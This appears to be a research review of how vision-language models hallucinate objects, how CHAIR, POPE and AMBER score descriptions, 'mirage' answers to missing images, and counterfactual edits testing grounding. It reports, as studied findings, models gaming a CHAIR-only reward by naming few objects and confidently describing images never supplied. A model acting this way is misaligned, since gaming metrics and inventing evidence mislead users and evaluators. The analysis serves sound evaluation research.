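As a description gets longer, more of the text before each new word is the model's own. Shin tracked a related score through 50 captions. The score is high when a word was already likely without the image and the image hardly changed the model's predictions. For words with substantial content, the average rose from 0.34 in the first 25 tokens to 0.52 after the fiftieth. For other tokens, such as "the" and "on", it was high from the start and changed little.

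*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in attention. In several models, the share of attention on image tokens fell as the answer grew longer. Hallucinated objects tended to come late in the answer and were much more common among the 30% of tokens with the least attention to the image. When LLaVA-1.5 correctly named a computer, its attention was concentrated on the computer, but when it invented a potted plant, its attention was spread across the picture.

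Attention weights can suggest where to look for errors, but they don't show that the picture caused a word. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the attention behind each word of the answer differed from the attention behind the user's instruction, for both real and hallucinated objects. The relationship between this difference and hallucination ran in the opposite direction in Qwen2.5-VL from the other three models. In the earliest layers, the difference rose along with hallucinations but had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final answer.

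### How researchers score descriptions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It is still one of the most common scores for object hallucination. A program extracts the objects that a caption mentions and checks them against a list of what is in the picture. CHAIR has a version for objects and one for captions:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
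- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

One of the paper's examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", written for a picture with no bench. The scoring program finds three objects in the caption, a person, a phone and a bench. One of the three is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIRs is 1 because the only caption contains a hallucination. Another captioning program wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores 0 on both. Yet a standard measure of similarity to human captions was higher for the caption with the bench, at 0.87 against 0.54.

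CHAIR doesn't penalise a caption for leaving things out. Suppose the picture contains five objects: the woman, her phone, a handbag, a car and an umbrella. Precision is the share of mentioned objects that are in the picture, and recall is the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions. The caption with the bench has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/5. The one without it has a precision of 1 and the same recall. "A woman" also has a precision of 1, but its recall is only 1/5. CHAIRi is 1 minus precision, so the last two captions both score 0.

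*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions like the one about the chair instead of free-form captions. Half the questions are about objects that are in the picture, and half are about objects that aren't. POPE has three sets of 3,000 questions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random set picks them at random, the popular set uses objects that are common in the whole collection of images, and the adversarial set uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. For the kitchen table, an adversarial question might be about a spoon. Without questions about absent objects, a model could score perfectly by always answering yes. MultiModal-GPT, an early model, answered yes to 99.97% of the random questions and was right about half the time.

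*AMBER* (2023) introduced a test with both free-form descriptions and yes-or-no questions. For descriptions, it reports CHAIR and three other measures. Cover is recall, the share of the listed objects that the description mentions. Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as things a model might imagine in that scene. It is meant to detect hallucinations that come from expectation. The overall AMBER score leaves out Cover and averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the yes-or-no questions.

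The two tests calculate CHAIR differently. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), AMBER calculates it for each description and then averages the results, whereas the original CHAIR pools the objects from all descriptions before calculating the rate. If one description has one hallucination among two objects and another has one among ten, AMBER's average is 0.30 and the pooled figure is 2/12, or 0.17.

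### Fewer errors by saying less

The length of a description can affect its hallucination rate more than which model wrote it. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, for short captions and found that 2.4% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated. When they asked for detailed descriptions, the figure was 27%.

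They also trained InstructBLIP by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. When the reward was based on CHAIR alone, precision rose from 72.9% to 93.7%, but recall fell from 71.3% to 20.6% because the model had learned to avoid errors by mentioning very few objects. Rewarding the harmonic mean of precision and recall instead gave almost the same precision, 93.2%, with a recall of 70.2%. The model could therefore become more precise without mentioning so few objects, but the reward based on CHAIR alone did not encourage it to mention more.

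Methods that leave the model's training unchanged can have the same problem. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six ways of reducing hallucination while a model writes, on three older models with about 7 billion parameters each. Hallucination and coverage generally fell together. The correlation was 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall, and 0.70 between the equivalent AMBER measures. Two methods, however, reduced hallucination on CHAIR while preserving recall. Most of the six made the models worse at questions about fine visual detail, and only two of the 18 combinations of method and model improved on those questions by more than one percentage point.

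Some training seems to do more than make a model cautious. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer whichever of its own descriptions better matched the image. Its CHAIR score on AMBER fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. Its accuracy on MMVP, a separate test of visual understanding, rose from 23.3% to 30.6%, which saying less would not explain. An earlier method, RLAIF-V, also lowered CHAIR, to 2.9%, but it reduced accuracy on another visual test, CV-Bench, from 61.9% to 42.4%, a loss that CHAIR scores alone would not have revealed.

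### Newer models, longer captions and several pictures

Current models write much longer descriptions than the captions CHAIR was designed for. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro describe 1,000 images, averaging about 200 words each. Annotators then corrected the factual errors and changed as little else as possible, so comparing the two versions shows exactly which words were wrong. The share of descriptions with errors varied widely by type of image, from 26% for nature photographs to 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters. Wang and colleagues chose images that were likely to cause errors, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

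The most common mistakes were about where things were in relation to each other for film frames and posters, and misread text for charts and screenshots. CHAIR checks only which objects a caption names, so it would miss both kinds.

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models by showing them several pictures at once and asking about the existence, number, attributes and positions of objects. The benchmark has 3,484 questions, such as "Which image contains more cars?" The models averaged 36.1%. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both released in 2025, scored 64.4% and 63.1%.

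On questions about whether objects were present, GPT-5 answered 88.6% correctly when the scene suggested an object that was missing, such as a frying pan in a kitchen. It scored 78.4% when the object was there but small or partly hidden, and 55.3% when there were more images. Overlooking an object was evidently a bigger problem for GPT-5 than inventing a plausible one. Some of the drop with more images may reflect a larger choice of wrong answers. To separate this effect from the difficulty of handling several images, Min and colleagues asked some models whether an object appeared in any of several images, then asked about each image separately and combined the answers. Every model did better with one image at a time, so the models could often recognise an object in a single image but still answer wrongly about the whole set.

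### Incomplete lists and unreliable judges

All these scores need a record of what is in the picture, and the record is never complete. CHAIR uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have labelled 80 kinds of objects. Salt shakers aren't among them, so CHAIR wouldn't count an invented salt shaker as an error. If a model correctly described "a giraffe salt shaker", however, CHAIR might count a hallucinated giraffe, because giraffes are one of the 80 kinds.

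COCO's annotators also overlooked some objects that are on the list, which makes a correct description look like a hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues reduced this problem by combining the labels with the objects people mentioned in their captions. Using either source alone made the hallucination rates too high. Min and colleagues used a more recent version of COCO whose creators had rechecked the images to add missing objects. Better annotations help, but a more detailed description is still more likely to mention something true that nobody recorded.

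A second model can also judge the description, but results from DetailVerifyBench are a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues gave models the image and the uncorrected description and asked them to mark the wrong words. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had the best F1 score, 0.13. Among three models from early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.07. Marking exactly the right words is a strict requirement, and a judge could do badly at it but still tell a good description from a bad one.

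The same models did much better with planted errors. To make these, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash alter facts in the corrected descriptions, then had GPT-5.2 look for the changes without the image and discarded the ones it found. The remaining errors were supposed to be detectable only with the picture, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 on them. A model's own mistakes are probably harder to find because they describe what another model would also predict. For example, one description of a Mac screenshot mentioned a Safari icon in the row of applications at the bottom of the screen. The icon is normally there but was missing from this picture, and most models failed to mark the error. A judge with the same language prior as the model it judges may therefore accept the errors that matter most for grounding.

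Nam and Jeong used a judge of this kind, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to choose which descriptions LLaVA-1.5 would be trained to favor. LLaVA-1.5 also improved on tests with known answers, so the judge must have been useful, but it could still have passed on some of its own biases.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Even with a perfect list of objects, a high score would show only that the descriptions were accurate, not that they depended on the image. CHAIR scores "fork" and "giraffe-shaped shaker" the same if both are on the table, although the model might have written "fork" whatever the picture showed. In an extreme case on POPE, MultiModal-GPT was right about nearly every object that was present because it answered yes to almost every question.

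It is harder to score well on POPE without using the picture, because half the correct answers are no. But a model could do well on the random questions by recognising only the type of scene. If it identifies a kitchen, it can answer that there is a sink and no surfboard. This strategy fails on the adversarial questions, where the absent objects are ones that such a scene usually contains. In Shin's tests, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes to 33 of roughly 1,200 random questions about absent objects, and to 141 of the same number of adversarial ones. Both sets had the same questions about objects that were present. So the model may have based some of its correct answers about those objects on the type of scene rather than on the objects themselves.

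To subtract the language prior, which may cause such errors, contrastive decoding chooses words partly by how much the image raised their probability. Shin found that the method increased LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions from 83.6% to 84.5%, but raised the share of hallucinated objects in its captions from 25.7% to 28.2%.

The accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, rose on all three sets of POPE questions even though it hallucinated more often. All 69 answers that changed went from no to yes. The model missed fewer objects that were there, which raised its accuracy, but the number of times it claimed to see an absent object also rose, from 60 to 84. Neither result can show whether any particular "yes" depended on the object in question. To find that out, an experimenter has to remove the object from the picture and ask again.

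## Removing or changing the picture

An experimenter can test whether a description depends on a picture by keeping the question the same while removing an object, editing another detail, swapping the whole picture for a different one or taking it away. A grounded description should change to match. If there is no picture, the answer should be that there is nothing to describe.

### Pictures that nobody supplied

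Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the simplest version of this test in *Mirage*. They compiled 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any pictures. The question set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, handwriting, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings.

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. When asked "What is the license plate number shown?" without an image, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that it was a Texas plate. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, again without an image, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in convincing detail.

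GPT-5 also served as the judge, counting any response that neither mentioned the missing image nor showed uncertainty as a mirage. The models, all from 2025, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

The wording of the prompt affects the mirage rate. A question about "the license plate shown" implies that there is one, so the rate partly measures how readily a model accepts a false assumption. The companies' chat apps pointed out the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface. That advantage disappeared when the researchers added a line saying that the message had one attachment.

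The invented findings were often alarming. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, using a prompt with the same false line about an attachment. "Normal" was one of the more frequent answers, but in total the model named diseases much more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore be told they have skin cancer.

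### Benchmark scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They define the mirage score as

accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks tended to have the highest.

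Suppose a model answers 56% of the questions correctly without the images and 75% with them. Its mirage score is 56 ÷ 75, or about 75%. But if each question has four options, random guessing would give 25%. A model that could only guess without the images would still have a mirage score of 25 ÷ 75, or 33%. Subtracting chance from both figures gives

(56 − 25) ÷ (75 − 25) = 31 ÷ 50 = 62%.

The correction assumes that a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer. If such a model gets 56 of 100 questions right without the images, it has worked out about 41 and guessed 15 of the other 59 correctly. If it gets 75 right with the images, it has worked out about 67 and guessed 8 of the other 33 correctly. Without the images, it can therefore still work out about 41 of those 67 answers, or 62%. The uncorrected score overstates how much of the model's ability remains, because it also counts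 lucky guesses, which are more common when the images are missing.

The correction matters even more for yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%.

The table shows the results of applying the correction to real models' published counts on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. The benchmark has 2,000 questions with five options each, so chance is 20%.

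| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the three with the images and the lowest without them. The same was true on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA and on MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects. Its lead therefore seems to come from the images, although it may also have declined to answer more often when they were missing. Asadi and colleagues state that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. These counts don't quite support that, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

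A model can answer some questions about pictures it doesn't have from general knowledge, and others may have been in its training data. It may also use patterns in how the questions and the wrong options were written. To find out how much such patterns can help a model, the researchers took a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which can't process images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen 2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

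This result is a serious problem for the benchmark because it shows that a model can outscore radiologists on a test of reading X-rays without seeing the X-rays. It shows little about how other models answer the questions, and even less about how radiologists do, since the radiologists presumably had not practised on 100,000 questions of the same kind.

### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when they told it to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the instruction in 23, better in five and equally well in two.

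They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses cues in the question that it doesn't use when told to guess. If so, the usual check misses many of the questions that a model can answer without the image. But this comparison involved only one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than what the model was told about the image.

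Their own method, B-Clean, leaves out the instruction. It has three main steps:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

An optional step is to train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, then remove any other questions it can answer.

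With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. But many of the removed questions may have been good. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of the questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those questions. The results are also meaningful only for the models that took part in the cleaning, as Asadi and colleagues point out.

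### Inventing a missing picture and ignoring a real one

A model that invents a description of a missing X-ray could still read a real one correctly, so these results don't show that models ignore images. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim models never use images.

The results on the cleaned benchmarks suggest that models often use the images. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, which none of the three models had answered correctly without images, they scored between 67% and 73% with the images, compared with about 25% for random guessing. On MicroVQA, however, they scored only 15% to 23%, about what guessing among five options would give. They may have ignored the microscope images or misinterpreted them.

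To show that a model ignores a picture it has, an experimenter needs at least two pictures that call for different answers to the same question. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express this comparison as

G = average of KL( p(answer | question, image) ‖ p(answer | question, other image) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only if they are identical. So G is zero exactly when changing the image makes no difference to the model's answers.

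An experimenter might ask a model "Which lung is the nodule in?" about two scans, one with a nodule on the left and one with a nodule on the right. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 for both scans, the divergence between its two answer distributions is zero, and its answer doesn't depend on which scan it is given. If it gives "left" 0.95 for the first scan and 0.10 for the second, the divergence is about 2 nats. A divergence above zero shows only that something in the picture affects the answer, and that could be a label in the corner rather than the nodule. The experimenter also has to check that the answer changes in the right direction.

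The possible changes to a picture therefore test different things.

| Change | What the same answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| No picture | The model can produce the answer from the text alone. |
| An unrelated picture | The model answers without making sure that the picture fits the question. |
| A similar picture with a different correct answer | The answer doesn't depend on what distinguishes the two pictures. |
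| The same picture with one detail edited | The answer doesn't depend on that detail. |

In the last case, the model may have failed to make out the detail, or registered it and still given the usual answer. Either way, its description isn't grounded in that detail.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training might do little to stop a model from ignoring pictures. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of yes-or-no question is "no" 90% of the time. A model that never looked at the picture and always gave "no" a probability of 0.9 would have an average training loss of 0.33 nats, while a model that read every picture perfectly would have a loss of zero. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the difference would be 0.69 nats. In general, the difference equals the information the picture adds about the answer once the question is known, so a model gains less in training by looking when the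 answers are easier to predict from the question. Ordinary training data also contain few questions with a missing or mismatched picture, so the model doesn't learn what to do in that situation.

### Blank and mismatched pictures

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models on questions from ten domains. They paired each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. A judge received captions of the images the models had been given, so that models that correctly described a wrong image would not count as producing a mirage. The models still produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the invalid images.

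In a related check with five commercial models, the accuracy gained from the correct image ranged from 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another. Because the gain depends so much on the questions, a general statement that models do or don't use pictures is of little use.

The researchers then trained the models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The mirage rate fell to between 3% and 18%, and most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same domain. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, it fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the correct images stayed within one percentage point. Training can thus greatly reduce the mirage rate while barely changing accuracy, which is another reason not to treat that rate as a measure of whether a model uses the pictures it has. After training, however, one model also declined to answer about 4% to 25% of questions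 with the correct image, depending on the training run.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that included newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 answered without any sign of uncertainty for 76% of the blank or unrelated images, Kimi K3 for 92% and GPT-5.4 for 97%. These figures are the paper's mirage rates multiplied by 4/3, because the paper reports mirages as a share of all inputs and only three quarters of the inputs had a blank or unrelated image.

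These rates may be too high, because the judge checked only for uncertainty. It could have counted a model as producing a mirage even if the model confidently said the picture showed a street instead of a lung. When Miah and colleagues asked the models to answer the question and also classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, the models accepted far fewer invalid images: 15% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. The models could evidently recognise most of the mismatches, but often didn't mention them unless asked to.

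### Two possible kinds of mirage

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model might answer without using the picture. It may answer directly from the text because the question makes one answer much more likely than the others, which the paper calls textual bias. Or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answer as if describing it, which the paper calls a spurious image. A question about a patient's symptoms might produce textual bias, while "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" might produce a spurious image.

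The researchers looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model answered the same question with and without the image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, the researchers labelled the response it gave with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled the response it gave with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out cases that fit neither description.

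A probe trained on such responses might learn only which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had another model rephrase each question four times. Sometimes one version led to a mirage-like response and another didn't, even though the image and the meaning of the question were the same. The researchers trained probes on these contrasting pairs of responses.

On VQA-RAD questions, a simple probe of the activations identified the right label 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time, so the activations contained some information that wasn't evident from the words alone. On the other two benchmarks, the same kind of probe was right between 57% and 68% of the time. A probe trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image reached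 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD. These figures are harder to interpret because the label itself comes from comparing the model's responses with and without the image.

The evidence for two separate kinds of mirage is indirect. Another model classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like responses as requiring an image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question alone raised the probability of the correct answer, relative to an empty prompt like "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro, but only about two thirds as likely on VQA-RAD. Mirages on VQA-RAD therefore seem less likely to come from clues in the text, and the researchers suggest that they come from spurious images. But training separate probes for questions that did and didn't seem to need an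 image did not improve the results, although one might expect it to if the two groups had different mechanisms.

Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis and acknowledge that their results are correlational. Their labels also depend on the disputed inference that a model didn't use an image if it responds much the same way without it. If a model guesses "no pneumonia" without the X-ray and then reads a healthy X-ray correctly, the two responses may be nearly identical, and the second would count as mirage-like even though the model used the image. Replacing the healthy X-ray with one that shows pneumonia would determine whether the model used the image. If the distinction is correct, removing predictable questions from benchmarks and training data would help with textual bias, but probably not with spurious images.

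### Familiar objects with an extra part

Changing one detail of a familiar object makes the picture conflict with what a model has learned about that object. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made pictures of 91 animals with an extra leg (23 birds and 68 mammals). They asked five models from 2025, "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered animals was 2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got none of the altered animals right.

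The pictures also included flags, chessboards, optical illusions and logos, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Across all seven types, the models averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers matched what Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38%, so the background apparently made the models more likely to give the usual answer.

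*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) gives evidence on whether the models are simply bad at counting. It reports that two small Qwen models scored 0% on the altered animals but nearly 100% on a comparison set of animals where expectation didn't interfere. Fine-tuning them to count legs on simple computer-drawn figures raised their accuracy on the altered animals to between 22% and 35%, but had much less effect on other objects.

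The information about the legs also gets into the model. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the output of the vision encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Something later must therefore prevent the information from determining the answer. The model may attend too little to the relevant parts of the image. Alzahrani and colleagues, whose pictures included the rabbit with four ears, found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the altered parts was 35% higher when it answered correctly. But when they increased the attention to those parts in 14 models, accuracy rose by only 3.3 percentage points, so attention is at most part of the explanation.

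Other interventions had similarly small effects. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised their accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, and letting four of them reason before answering added 3.8. The models missed removed parts much more often than added ones, giving the usual number for about two thirds of the images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

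Performance depends heavily on what has changed. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at counting fell from 93% on original images to 15% on edited ones, where 84.5% of its answers gave the expected count. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 58% on questions about whether something was present, but rose from 73% to 85% on industrial images. Animal legs are thus an unusually hard case, and models do not ignore every surprising detail to the same extent.

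The expectation can also come from the rest of the picture. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. Of the models' wrong counts for that cell, 56% were the number that fit the pattern. The models could only have got that number from the picture, so those answers depended on the surrounding cells and not on the changed one.

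### Editing the evidence a model cites

A model asked to explain its answer can usually cite something in the picture. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) tests these explanations by changing whatever the model cites. In one example, a model identified a tennis racket, citing its strings. An image editor then replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's. The model gave the same answer and cited the strings again, although there were none.

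The procedure is largely automatic. A language model extracts the visual features that the explanation mentions and writes instructions for the image editor. Software checks that the edit changed the intended area and left most of the rest unchanged. The model under test then answers and explains again, and another language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation each fit the edited picture.

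The answer doesn't always have to change when the picture does. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still recognise the car after someone removes the headlights, but its explanation should no longer cite them. An edit therefore counts as a success only if the new answer is reasonable and the new explanation relies on things still in the picture.

Ding and colleagues applied the test to 300 image-question pairs about everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects. They edited each image up to twice. Of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a success rate of 60%, and the others ranged from 44% to 57%. All six did worst on the questions about positions. The models usually did better on answers than on explanations. After the first edit, for example, 71% of Gemini's answers fitted the new picture, but only 61% of its explanations did.

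Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 edits and gave the same verdict on 88, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 83 of those 88. The choice of judge still affected the score. When GPT-5.2 extracted the features and judged the responses, Gemini's success rate fell to 54%.

If a description fails this test, that is strong evidence that it isn't grounded in the feature it mentions, provided that the edit worked. Passing is harder to interpret. A model might recognise a racket by the tennis court around it, but mention the strings in its explanation because people usually do. If the strings were edited out, it could still answer "racket" and mention the handle instead. Both explanations would describe the picture correctly, but neither would mention the court, which the answer was based on.

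## Descriptions of scenes a model is asked to imagine

An experimenter can check a model's description of a photograph by editing the photograph and seeing whether the description changes to match. When a user asks a model to picture a scene, turn part of it around and say what it sees, there is no image to edit. The answer isn't a mirage either, because nobody has pretended to supply an image.

The instructions still define a scene, so anyone can draw it to check whether the model named the right thing. But "I see an umbrella" also seems to describe something happening inside the model. If "I see" reports anything, it must report an internal state.

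### Naming a figure made of letters

Psychologists use a similar task with people. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, asked 12 students to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left and place a capital J at the bottom. The rotated D has its curve on top and its straight side at the bottom. With the J below it, the figure looks like an umbrella.

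After each step, the students guessed what the figure would become, and at the end they drew it. Eleven drew it correctly. Ten of those 11 had already named the umbrella from imagination, and none had guessed it before the last step. Across all six figures, the students drew the right figure in 48 of 72 attempts and had named it in 23 of those 48. When a drawing was badly wrong, they almost never gave the intended answer, so they were probably not guessing from the names of the parts.

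Finke and colleagues were responding to a 1985 study by Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg, who used ambiguous drawings such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People who had memorised such a drawing under one interpretation never found the other in their mental image, although they could find it after drawing the figure from memory. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image contains only an interpretation, such as "a duck", not the uninterpreted lines. But the students in Finke's study who began with "a D on its side above a J" arrived at "an umbrella", so their images must have contained enough geometry to support a second interpretation.

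### Mental pictures or mental descriptions

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images preserve the geometry of what they represent, much as a picture does. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they are propositional, made up of something like statements ("the curve is above the line"), with no inner picture.

Some of the best-known evidence that mental images are like pictures comes from mental rotation. According to *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), the time people take to decide whether two drawings show the same object increases linearly with the angle between them, as if people were turning a picture at a steady speed. Pylyshyn argued that people know how turning objects look and may instead be simulating how long a real turn would take.

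The umbrella example is a problem for the view that an image is only a label, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a sufficiently detailed description also contains geometry. A list of coordinates for every line in the figure would be enough to work out that it looks like an umbrella.

### Artificial Phantasia

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave the task to language models as text. They wrote 48 new items with two to four steps and reworded 12 of the original ones. In one new item, two lowercase o's touch side by side, a third rests on top in the middle, and a v touches the bottom. The figure could be an ice cream, some balloons or a bunch of flowers.

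Several answers can be reasonable, so 376 people rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales averaged these ratings with their own, partly because the other raters gave high marks to literal answers such as "bd". For comparison, 100 people each listened to recordings of 15 items and answered without drawing.

| | Mean score |
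|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales count o3 among the models that outperformed people, but its p-value of 0.0067 is above their threshold of 0.0028, which is corrected for multiple comparisons. The three models that scored higher than o3 have p-values well below the threshold. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' scores, because most of the items were new and no model solved all the old ones.

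GPT-5 scored higher when it reasoned more before answering, with 2.04 at minimal reasoning, 2.53 at low, 2.97 at medium and 3.35 at high, although the difference between medium and high was not statistically significant. o3's score fell when it had to produce and modify an image at each step, and two weaker models showed no significant change when they did the same.

McCarty and Morales argue from these results that propositional reasoning may be enough for a task that psychologists thought required mental pictures. The models mainly process language, they did better when they wrote more of it, and pictures gave them no advantage. However, image generators often combine parts incorrectly, so o3's own drawings may have misled it. The lack of advantage from pictures is therefore weak evidence about whether o3 had a usable layout in its activations.

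The companies also disclose little about how they build and train these models. Some of the models' information about shapes may come from pictures, even if they reason about it in a language-like form. Comparing Qwen 3 with Qwen 3 VL, which accepts images, might have helped to show whether it does, but both scored poorly and the difference between them wasn't significant.

McCarty and Morales consider another explanation, that a model might have spatial imagery (position, orientation and movement) without object imagery (colour, texture and fine detail). *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) draws the same distinction but argues that language models struggle with spatial imagery, especially rotations in three dimensions. Such rotations are much harder to put into words than rotating a letter D.

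### People who see nothing

Between 1% and 4% of people report having no conscious mental images, a condition called aphantasia. If the letter task required such images, these people should fail it. Yet they do almost as well as everyone else on many tasks designed to measure imagery, and they often say they rely on words. One of McCarty and Morales's 100 participants had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of imagery but the fifth-highest score on the task. Across all participants, vividness did not predict success.

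One person is not much evidence, and researchers disagree about whether people with aphantasia use words, spatial imagery or unconscious pictures. But the case illustrates how two people can both answer "umbrella" when one truthfully reports seeing it and the other truthfully reports seeing nothing. We therefore can't determine from the answer alone which of them had an image.

### What "I see" adds

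A correct answer to a new item is good evidence that a model used spatial information, because the answer depends on how the parts fit together. Changing one step of the instructions would make the evidence stronger. If the D were turned to the right, its curve would be at the bottom, and the figure would look more like a bowl on a hook. A model that still answered "umbrella" would probably be relying on the letters rather than their arrangement. An answer that changed to fit would be grounded in the instructions.

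"I see" is a separate claim from the description that follows it. A model can write these words because the user asked what it sees, or because people use them when they describe mental images. It could write them after computing something like a picture, working through a list of relations, or reading the answer from its own written reasoning. In the last case, the model might write "the flat side is now at the bottom" and use that sentence in the next step. Anyone who read the reasoning could get the answer the same way, so the answer would fail Lindsey's internality condition.

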